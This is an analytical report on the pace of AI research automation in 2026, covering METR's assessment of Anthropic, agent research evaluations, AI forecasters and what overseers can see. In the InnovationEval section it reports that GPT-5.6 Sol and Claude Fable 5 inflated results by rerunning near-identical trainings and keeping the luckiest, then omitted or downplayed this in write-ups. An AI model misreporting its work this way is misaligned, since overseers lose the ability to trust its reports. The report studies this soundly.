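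In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 162.1, matching Mythos 5 within the margin of error. It was the first Opus model above the old trend line, so the jump was no longer limited to the larger Mythos models. Anthropic called the picture "not conclusive" and did not read the score as a further change of slope. The 95% interval for Opus 5 ran from 158.0 to 167.3, a width equal to about seven months of progress at the old rate.

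Four months and four more models were enough to rule out a lasting fourfold acceleration but not a twofold one. METR's estimate that the pace had doubled came only in November and relied on access to internal data.

### The cost of acting too soon

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* works out what a lasting acceleration might have meant in April, though it calls the scenario unlikely. It converts the jump into a task time horizon of 87 hours for Mythos Preview and assumes that the horizon doubles every month from then on. At that rate, AI could complete tasks that take a person more than five years by the end of 2026. An overseer who acted on that projection would probably have been responding to a false alarm, since METR judged in June that Mythos 5 was roughly on trend.

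When real accelerations are rare, even a good test can produce a large share of false alarms. Suppose an acceleration has begun in 100 of 1,000 cases, and the test has the 5% error rates that Li and colleagues use. It would raise 95 correct alarms and 45 false ones, so about a third of all alarms would be false. Each false alarm could lead to needless restrictions on research and make people less willing to believe the next alarm.

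Missing an acceleration could do far more harm than a false alarm. An overseer who thinks it would do nine times as much harm should act once the probability of acceleration passes 10%. The April data may have met that standard, but they fell far short for an overseer who needed to be 95% sure.

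## What automated experiments and AI forecasters can do so far

Overseers would have more time to recognise an acceleration if it came from many small improvements than if it depended on a few large discoveries. In 2026 several groups gave AI agents real research to do, and their results offer some evidence about which pattern to expect. Other groups compared AI forecasters with skilled human ones. Those comparisons help test the premise that better forecasting won't make up for the ways automation makes progress harder to forecast.

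### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test Epoch AI built around a discovery that people had already made. Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO) is a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each AI agent had 3,000 hours of GPU time (GPUs are the chips that train AI models) and no internet access. It had to invent a training technique that beat a strong existing one, and Epoch AI compared the gain with SDPO's. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper, so they couldn't succeed by remembering it.

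GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it slowed training, and achieved 15% at equal training time. Even that gain seems to have come from older methods the model had access to. Claude Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from the luckiest ones. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will typically score about 1.5 points above the true average, so a useless method can appear to work. This problem came up in both models' reasoning. Fable 5 called its reruns "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out. A person would therefore have to check each result, which would take up some of the time that automation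 saves.

The training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, probably included SDPO. Astra got the highest score by partly recreating the technique, without crediting it. Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several poor results. Neither matched the original paper's results, so the agents struggle to make a good idea work as well as to come up with one.

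This test covers one discovery, so it doesn't measure how often agents would succeed across many. Owen and Bye think recent models do far better on it than models from a year earlier would have.

### Two unpublished research questions

InnovationEval gave the agents a score to improve, but much research has none because the researcher has to decide what would count as an answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an AI agent the central questions of two unpublished conference papers and asked original authors to grade what it wrote. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about how to detect a change in the data reaching a certain kind of model.

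The agent was Claude Opus 4.8, running in general-purpose agent software. For each question it had six days, GPU time, full web access and $3,000 to spend on model use. It reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, with almost no technical help from people. The authors still rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

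The agent's early ideas resembled those of the human researchers, but it dropped them too soon. On the personas question, it planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. On the other question, it tried a few signals in small tests, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal existed. It finished with less than half its model budget spent on each question. AI reviewers repeatedly rejected its drafts for many of the same reasons that the human graders later gave, and it responded by adding caveats instead of changing its approach. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all the same failures recurred.

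The graders knew an AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers to the same questions, so they may have been harsh. Two papers are also a very small sample, and it isn't clear how much the work at AI companies resembles work on these questions. If most progress comes from improving well-defined scores, agents could speed it up a great deal without writing an acceptable paper.

Before the runs, twelve people who work on AI research, evaluation or policy predicted the results. They gave a median 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance. Nearly all expected the agent to take shortcuts, which it did. But nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering expected the agent to get stuck in errors it couldn't fix, and it got past every error except a bug in the agent software itself. The forecasters were specialists who knew which software the agent would use and were predicting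 only weeks ahead, while regulators usually have to predict the abilities of models that don't exist yet.

### What companies report about their own research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks without human help. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) that estimated success was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs a finished model for users.

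In September, OpenAI explained how it got an earlier round of these figures in its first post, *Research acceleration* (2026). An AI agent classified past sessions as successes or failures and estimated how long each task would have taken a person. OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. The excluded sessions may not be typical, since it is easier to tell whether a program runs than whether an analysis is right. People also stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

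The rise since March may partly reflect what researchers chose to delegate. If agents did only the two types of work above, in equal amounts, they would succeed 52% of the time. If monitoring then grew to three-quarters of the work, the rate would rise to about 66% with no improvement in the agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that OpenAI's mix of tasks did change, so better models and better delegation could both have contributed. METR's pilot study avoided this problem by giving everyone the same task and assigning the AI model at random, but it covered only one task.

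In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic reported the share of its research and development that AI leads. The Rundown AI gives the figure as 26% in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "leads" a task if it completes most of the work from a broad prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic weights tasks by the human working time they represent, and Claude itself provides some of the ratings.

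Neither company's figure measures speed. If Claude did 26% of the work and needed no human time for it, the same staff could do about 1.35 times as much (1/0.74). The true uplift could be lower, because supervision takes time, or higher, because Claude also helps with tasks it doesn't lead. In a survey of 101 OpenAI staff, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team for three months of access to the best agents. If they judged this correctly, six people with agents do at least as much as ten without, an uplift of about 1.7. Yet the agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day, so most of their running time did not replace an equal amount of human work.

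AI progress may still be speeding up overall, despite the poor results on open-ended research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's progress had sped up and that help from AI probably explained most of the speedup.

### Small steps or rare breakthroughs

Most automated research so far is a search for better scores. In Google's AlphaEvolve, from 2025, for example, a language model proposes changes to a program, a computer tests every version, and an evolutionary search builds on the results, according to a survey by Kirgis and colleagues. The survey also lists similar later systems, including one that repeatedly edits the training code of a small language model and another in which coding agents rewrite their own code.

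A search like this favours small steps because it keeps only immediate gains. It will tend to discard new methods, which often do worse at first than old ones that people have spent years adjusting. Opus 4.8 similarly abandoned its most ambitious hypotheses after small tests.

The largest public experiment of this kind had the same bias towards small gains. In Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, 18 AI models without internet access made 153 attempts to train a small language model in fewer steps. The starting recipe took 3,290 steps to reach the target loss, and the best human recipe took 2,600. To claim an improvement, an agent had to train its recipe eight times and beat the target loss on average, by a margin that luck alone would produce about once in a thousand tries. The table shows, for five of the models, how much of the gap between the starting recipe and the best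 human recipe they closed.

| Model | Gap closed in 24 hours | Gap closed by best run | Length of best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% | 1.1 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days |

No run produced a fundamentally new method. The models found much the same ideas, nearly all close to published work, and the stronger models got better results by testing them more carefully. Weaker models dropped good ideas after one unlucky run or because of bugs in their own code. Fable 5 retested ideas that had failed earlier and tried pairs of changes that hurt results individually but improved them together. One late retest saved 31 steps, or about 1% of the total.

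In Li and colleagues' model, an observer can recognise an acceleration fairly early when improvements are this small. Gains also became harder to find during the experiment. Fable 5 saved 280 steps on its first day and then about 37 a day for the rest of its run. With its ability fixed and one problem to work on, it made fairly smooth progress that slowed down.

Results jumped when new models came out. Opus 5 appeared about two months after Opus 4.8 and closed more than twice as much of the gap in a day. A company that switches its agents to a better model could see its research output rise suddenly, even if each improvement the agents find is small. The exact ratios are unreliable because results on this task vary a lot between runs and the table shows only each model's best run. Prime Intellect is also unsure whether methods found this way would help train large models.

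AI's contributions appear to be getting larger. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 made mostly minor changes, such as cutting training from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75. Claude Fable, which started from a stronger solution, added new ideas. When asked about some of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI staff credited people with them, but they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

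In June, Anthropic described a similar division of work between AI and people. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, the company believes Claude can handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts. That would leave the largest and least predictable steps to people.

Agents can make large discoveries more frequent without inventing anything themselves. Suppose one in 200 ideas a team tests is a breakthrough. A team that tests 50 ideas a year waits an average of four years for one. If agents take over the engineering and the team tests 200 ideas a year, the average wait falls to one year. The date of the next breakthrough would be just as uncertain relative to the average wait, but forecasters would have, on average, a quarter of the time to study each new method before the next one arrived.

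In the near term, AI progress will therefore most likely be a steady flow of small improvements, which speeds up when a better model arrives, with occasional breakthroughs that still come mainly from people. Anyone who can see the small improvements should find them fairly easy to forecast, but the breakthroughs will probably be no easier to forecast than reasoning models were.

### How good AI forecasters have become

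AI forecasters have improved quickly. The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal contest in which people and AI systems answer about fifty questions on subjects such as elections and wars. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people took the top two places in one 2026 contest and an AI system from the company Preseen came third. *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, 2026) reports that AI systems took the top two places in September 2026, the first time an AI had won. With so few questions, luck strongly influences who wins.

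A better comparison uses teams, which average out some of the luck. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports one on questions from May to August. The team of ten professional forecasters scored 0.26 points per question higher than the team of the ten best bots, a difference that was not statistically significant. The gap had been 20 points a year earlier.

Models without much special engineering do less well. *AI forecasting in 2026* follows simple bots that Metaculus runs itself. In the spring 2026 Cup, one built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd out of 1,130 human entrants, but its overall rank looked better because most people skip questions. It also came 33rd among the 54 people who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, so most of the regular forecasters beat it.

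ForecastBench, a continuously updated test from the Forecasting Research Institute, shows similar results with more questions. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the institute cautions that its superforecasters last made predictions in 2024, so it has had to estimate how well they would have done on newer questions.

Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters receive the current market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared forecasters' performance with the result of simply repeating that price. ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by August. If none had any skill beyond the price, about 26 would still appear to beat it by chance at the usual 5% significance level. After correcting for this, the paper found that none beat the price and 442 did worse. The superforecasters' median came close but did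 not beat it.

This is a serious limitation for questions about AI progress, because a forecaster that mostly follows the market is only as accurate as the market. In May 2026, traders on Manifold gave a 4% chance to a FrontierMath score that Claude Fable 5 reached that summer. Skill on ForecastBench's market questions gives little reason to think that an AI forecaster would have made a better forecast.

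### Predicting which research will work

AI could also improve forecasts by predicting which research ideas will succeed. Anthropic compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Choosing the next step in a project that people have already set up is easier than predicting whether the project will succeed.

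The AI reviewers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had some of the skill that such predictions require. They found most of the serious flaws in the agent's papers, though they buried them among minor complaints. It isn't known whether they could recognise good research, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have got the same results.

A company with a reliable predictor of research results would use it first to skip experiments that are likely to fail. This would speed up the company's progress and make it more predictable to its own staff. Outsiders would face the faster progress without seeing the predictions.

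### Whether better forecasts would be enough

Forecasting contests don't test the abilities overseers need most. Their questions usually close within a few months, while passing a law or building a vaccine factory takes years. Bots in the main tournament also don't have to update their forecasts, according to *Announcing Metaculus Summer 2026 FutureEval Bot Tournament*. An overseer trying to recognise an acceleration in AI progress would have to revise their forecast with each new model.

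Contest questions also have many precedents. There have been hundreds of national elections, but only one or two clear changes in the pace of AI progress. With so few cases, it is hard to tell a good forecaster of accelerations from a bad one. Suppose one AI system puts the chance of an acceleration at 10% a year and another at 20%. The first forecast implies a 59% chance of five years without an acceleration, and the second implies 33%, so five such years would be weak evidence for the first.

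Asking several AI systems for a forecast helps less if they make the same mistakes. Averaging ten forecasts with independent errors cuts the typical error by 68%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging cuts it by only 20%, and adding more systems barely helps. The 18 models in Prime Intellect's experiment came up with very similar research ideas. If they also share assumptions about how fast AI will improve, their agreement on a forecast would be weaker evidence that the forecast is right.

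Even a large gain in forecasting skill might not restore the predictability horizon. Under steady growth, halving the error in the growth rate doubles the horizon, which would fully offset a doubling of speed. Under accelerating growth, with returns to research effort of 1.386, halving a 10% error in that figure extends the horizon only from about 10 months to about 12. Growth by then is so fast that even a small remaining error soon puts the forecast off by a factor of two.

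The fifth premise is therefore strong if feedback from AI research is strong, and doubtful if that feedback is weak. At today's level of automation, better forecasts could plausibly make up for a moderate increase in speed if overseers have access to them.

AI companies are better placed than their overseers to benefit from these tools. OpenAI's median researcher used AI worth $2,400 a day at list prices in October, or about $600,000 over a working year of 250 days, and few regulators could spend that much per analyst. Forecasting systems may become cheap enough for any government to use. Even then, an overseer could run the same system as an AI company and get a worse forecast, because the company can give the system unpublished training results.

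## The acceleration measured at Anthropic in 2026, and who foresaw it

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, including some unpublished training results, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the data analysis.

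Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks (those with clear instructions and results that are easy to grade) about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They guessed that AI caused most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80% of it. The team was not unanimous, as Brinsa points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). The summary of an Associated Press story in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) left out the restriction to well-specified tasks.

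### How firm the estimate is

METR's main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's internal capabilities index.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times |
| AECI, 95% interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| AECI, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

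In *dprkay's Shortform*, a set of comments on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) puts the newer trend at about 29 points a year, which implies that the older one was about 15. An overseer who used the 95% interval to project the index a year ahead would expect a gain of anywhere from 23 to 43 points. That 20-point range is more than a year of progress at the old rate.

Even this interval is too narrow, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. An index estimates ability from the share of problems a model solves, so analysts also have to assume how difficulty is spread across those problems. When a model solves nearly all of them, this assumption strongly affects how much better it appears than its predecessor. The result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions, and METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

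Unlike everyone who had argued about Claude Mythos Preview in the spring, METR could include models that Anthropic had never released. It dated each one by the day most Anthropic employees could use it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone fit a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change of pace. The unreleased models make that interpretation much harder to defend.

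They don't rule out a mixture. When dprkay redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos, a later slope of 1.63 times the earlier one also fit the data quite well. When dprkay delayed the change of slope until ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, the ratio was 1.69. dprkay tentatively concludes that the pace is now about double, but was nearer 1.5 times for much of 2026.

### Whether AI was the cause

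METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks that factors other than AI probably mattered a great deal in late 2025, and that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the speed-up. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. A third preferred an explanation that did not involve AI, which Anthropic redacted. The staff did not agree on the cause.

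AI was mostly helping people rather than replacing them. METR found that AI working alone was not yet able to produce major advances in the core of model training, although staff reported seeing "signs of life".

Soon after the assessment came out, the blogger nostalgebraist proposed a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. Anthropic may have got the benefits of large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI. According to nostalgebraist, the public capabilities index shows that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models didn't speed up until late 2025, and then by about as much. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because agents in 2024 weren't good enough.

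The figure for all developers fits this explanation. If OpenAI was already on the faster trend for most of the comparison period, the industry's later speed-up should look smaller than Anthropic's, and it does (1.4 against 1.9). METR suggests the gap could also exist because earlier scores understated the abilities of Anthropic's models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

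METR's view is compatible with a late boost from reinforcement learning at the start of the acceleration. The dispute is over what has kept progress fast since then. METR attributes the sustained pace mainly to AI, but its reasons are redacted.

### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR reports that the redactions removed a majority of the evidence its team had found most informative. METR could list the missing items, which were key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, a finding that overseers would badly want to check but cannot.

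Anthropic said it redacted the details because they could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. METR wrote that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Full publication would not have settled the question either. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained unsure how to combine them. Outsiders could have checked METR's reasoning but might well have disagreed about the answer.

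METR's access was limited. It neither asked for nor got a chance to try the unreleased models. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. It also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

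### How much faster the researchers must be working

If AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) estimates this speedup in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

1. If AI speeds up only the search for better methods, and not the growth of training compute, methods have to improve at more than twice the old rate for effective compute to grow twice as fast. Cotra puts the necessary increase at 2.5 to 3 times, then widens this to 2 to 3 times because the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.
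2. Finding better methods takes labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour times compute. If AI doesn't also increase the compute, finding methods twice as fast takes four times the labour, and three times as fast takes nine times.
3. Faster discovery uses up the easy ideas sooner. The uplift then has to keep growing just to hold the new pace, so after several months Cotra's guess for the labour uplift is about 10.

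The first step follows from a simple formula. If compute supplied a share s of the old growth, methods have to improve m times as fast to raise the overall pace to P times its old level, where

m = (P − s) / (1 − s)

For a doubling, m is 2.5 if compute supplied a third of the growth and 3 if it supplied half. The table applies the first two steps to the range of speed-ups that would not surprise METR. It assumes that compute supplied 40% of the old growth and that AI caused 80% of each speed-up.

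| Overall pace | Pace with AI's part alone | Improvement in methods | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.24 times | 1.4 times as fast | 2 |
| 1.9 times | 1.72 times | 2.2 times as fast | 5 |
| 3 times | 2.6 times | 3.7 times as fast | 13 |

The uncertainty grows at each step, from a factor of 2.3 in the pace to a factor of more than six in the uplift.

Cotra finds it striking that the guess of 10 is close to Anthropic employees' own estimates. In informal polls, where they voted with emoji reactions, employees estimated that the best internal model sped them up about 12 times on average. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. In its review of the February risk report, it had criticised an earlier staff survey, partly for its sample size and how it framed its questions. The agreement is also less impressive than it looks, because the plausible range before the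 third step was 2 to 13.

The comparison is more useful for checking Anthropic's view in April that doubling the pace would take roughly a fortyfold uplift, ten times what staff then reported. If METR is right, the pace had doubled six months later with a reported twelvefold uplift. Overseers who relied on Anthropic's conversion from uplift to pace would have thought they had much more time before the pace doubled.

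### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. As Cotra describes the July 2026 version, the company meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if automation is a plausible cause.

In its public August risk report, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2", as Brinsa recounts. METR also read the private version, which was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it added that exceeding 2 overall seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

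METR argued that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The criticism is fair, because the difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in any of these measurements. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

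In early November, Anthropic stated in the filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra interpreted METR's assessment to mean that Anthropic already had. Anthropic said in an amended filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

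Anthropic's public position on the threshold changed from "not yet" to "met" in under three months. Its private estimate had been close to the threshold throughout, so the change seemed sudden partly because Anthropic reported an uncertain number as a yes or a no. Anthropic judged the threshold met partly because of what it expected to happen, so outsiders would need its internal forecasts to check the decision. METR saw those forecasts but could not publish them.

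### What forecasters had expected

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, had published model-based forecasts in August. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) compare these forecasts with METR's findings, which they take to imply that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. The most aggressive of the August forecasts, Daniel Kokotajlo's, put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. Lifland and colleagues estimate that the real acceleration was five months ahead of the one in *AI 2027*.

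Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year. METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration either.

An older forecast has not yet been resolved. In August 2025 METR published a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute in which eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration before 2029. This meant a two-year period in which effective compute grows by at least as large a factor as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

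METR then asked both groups how they would answer if AI outperformed people at open-ended research projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' median barely changed, reaching 20.5%. They would have learned little from better scores on day-long research tasks, since many already expected those scores. Both groups thought that any large acceleration would come from improvements made after a model's initial training, not from faster growth in hardware.

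A doubling at one company doesn't settle that question, because two years at twice the old pace would deliver four years of progress rather than six, and the baseline is also different. The sample was tiny, and some participants seem to have understood the definitions differently. Still, most of them thought threefold acceleration was unlikely, and METR would now not be surprised by a threefold pace at Anthropic, though on a narrower measure.

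Forecasters changed their minds quickly after the assessment:

- Kokotajlo had put a 50% chance on a "superhuman AI researcher" arriving before 2029. This is roughly an AI system that a company would choose over the best human researchers working without AI. In November everyone who contributed to the update at the AI Futures Project expected one in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed development.
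- The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, went from expecting superintelligence in most of a decade to expecting it by 2030. Patel cites METR's result among other evidence.
- Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worried that others were overreacting.

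Lifland and colleagues used several methods, which gave widely different dates. Keeping only the runs of their model that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 gave a median date of February 2027. Extending the recent pace with no further acceleration gave a date before the end of 2027. Extrapolating staff-reported uplift gave mid-2028. The last date leaves about six times as long to prepare as the first, counting from November 2026.

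### Why they missed it

One possible reason is that feedback makes AI progress inherently hard to predict. This explains well why the November forecasts disagree, since they differ mainly in how strongly they expect progress to compound. It doesn't explain the miss in August well, because a small error can't grow much in three months. In the growth equation with returns to research effort of 1.386, a 10% error in that figure changes the pace of progress by only about 9% after three months, even under full automation. To be so surprised in November, the forecasters must already have been wrong in August about how fast Anthropic was moving or how much AI was helping.

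Forecasters also underestimated progress on MATH and at the mathematical olympiad when people did nearly all the research, so another underestimate is not strong evidence of feedback. Lifland and colleagues looked for errors in their model's structure and parameters but reached no strong conclusion.

Lack of information fits the August miss better. The private version of that month's risk report already had a central estimate just below 2, but the public version did not include one. Outsiders also could not see the unreleased models that made the new trend clearer.

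Mowshowitz disagrees that so much was hidden. People inside the companies had been saying loudly that progress was fast and accelerating, and the Claude Opus 5.5 system card had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times about six weeks before METR's assessment. On this view, outsiders had been told and hadn't listened. The AI Futures Project has a partial excuse, because its forecast came out before that system card, but anyone who still expected a speed-up of 1.2 times in October does not.

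But outsiders had reasons for doubt, since companies benefit from being thought to lead, and in the spring staff had overestimated Mythos Preview's research contributions. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, asked Anthropic in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* to explain the basis for its productivity figure, ideally with an outside party interviewing the staff. According to the title, the figure would mean radically shorter timelines if it was true. Forecasters were waiting for verification as much as for facts, and METR's assessment had such an effect because it provided some verification.

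The third possibility is that the acceleration was smaller than METR's headline figure suggests. If the pace rose only 1.4-fold and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone sped up progress 1.32-fold, almost exactly the top of Greenblatt's range. In that case, the AI Futures forecast would also have been correct.

Of the three explanations for the surprise, poor information about the present is the best, and noise is a serious second. Disclosure could therefore have prevented much of the surprise, but only if outsiders could have trusted it. It would have done less to narrow the range of forecasts for 2027 and 2028, because people who accept the same measurement still disagree about those years because of feedback.

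### One company and one measurement

How far a forecaster should move depends on how reliable the measurement is. Suppose METR would report a doubling 80% of the time if AI had sped up progress by 1.7 times or more, and 20% of the time if it hadn't. A forecaster who had given such a speedup a 4% chance should raise that to 14% after a report of a doubling. If the rates were 95% and 5%, the forecaster should raise it to 44%. Lifland and colleagues moved further than this. They had other evidence as well, but they must also have put less trust in their August model than its 4% implied.

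In November, a second company, OpenAI, published the pretraining loss (the loss before any reinforcement learning) of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, by METR's Cotra and Denain (2026), found that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast.

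This looks like a far larger acceleration than Anthropic's, but it has an ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model that came out around the break as two years of research bearing fruit at once. gw's null hypothesis is that the sudden drop came mainly from delayed human work and a backlog of unused compute.

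OpenAI's figures on its own research also raise doubts about Anthropic's. Grendel1209 (2026) observes in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that AI use by OpenAI's researchers has grown about tenfold since July, while the number of experiments each one runs has almost stopped rising. If AI had doubled Anthropic's pace, a company with models nearly as good ought to show a large effect too. The objection has some force, but a shortage of compute could be limiting the number of experiments while AI helps researchers choose better ones.

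In December, Jared Kaplan replied to OpenAI by publishing Anthropic's own pretraining loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Pretraining loss leaves out everything a model learns in reinforcement learning, so the curve cannot directly test nostalgebraist's explanation, but later scores on the capabilities index can. If Anthropic was only catching up with OpenAI's methods, its new trend on the index should stay roughly straight, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If AI is feeding back into the research strongly enough, the trend should keep getting steeper.

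## What overseers can see of research inside the companies

OpenAI and Anthropic chose to publish the figures that forecasters argued over in November, and overseers could not have obtained them on their own. The fourth premise of the argument is that the measures overseers depend on either stop being useful or are unavailable to them. Saturated tests are no longer useful. Whether overseers can use the other measures depends on what companies must disclose and whether anyone would understand it.

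### Why the evidence moves indoors

When people do the research, a company has to hire to go faster, and outsiders can see its job advertisements and count its staff. A company with capable agents can expand its research by giving them more computing time, which leaves little public trace. Toner and colleagues warn that employment figures may be slow to reflect the change, because a company could sideline its researchers before it changes its hiring. With fewer people involved, fewer could alert a regulator. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety group Apollo Research, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time by August 2026.

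Companies also use their strongest models internally before releasing them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) gives Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra as examples. There is little public evidence on how long this delay usually is, although the companies must know. Toner and colleagues count the gap between internal and public models among the easiest figures to collect.

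Even if the delay before release stays fixed, the gap between internal and public models grows as progress speeds up. Suppose companies use each model for three months before releasing it. If capability doubles every 4.5 months, the internal models are about 1.6 times as capable as the public ones, and if it doubles every 2.25 months, they are about 2.5 times as capable. The delay could also grow, since a company whose lead depends on automated research has a reason to keep its best model to itself, although the model earns nothing from customers until it is released.

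Companies publish long reports on their models, but these describe individual models at release. Pistillo and colleagues point out that the reports don't cover how a company organises its research or how much of that research AI agents do. Companies disclose that information voluntarily and sporadically, each using its own measures.

### What the law requires

According to *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025), the American and British government institutes that test AI models had no way in April 2025 to track the models companies were using internally. Legislators and regulators have since written three sets of rules that cover internal use: *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53; New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*; and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

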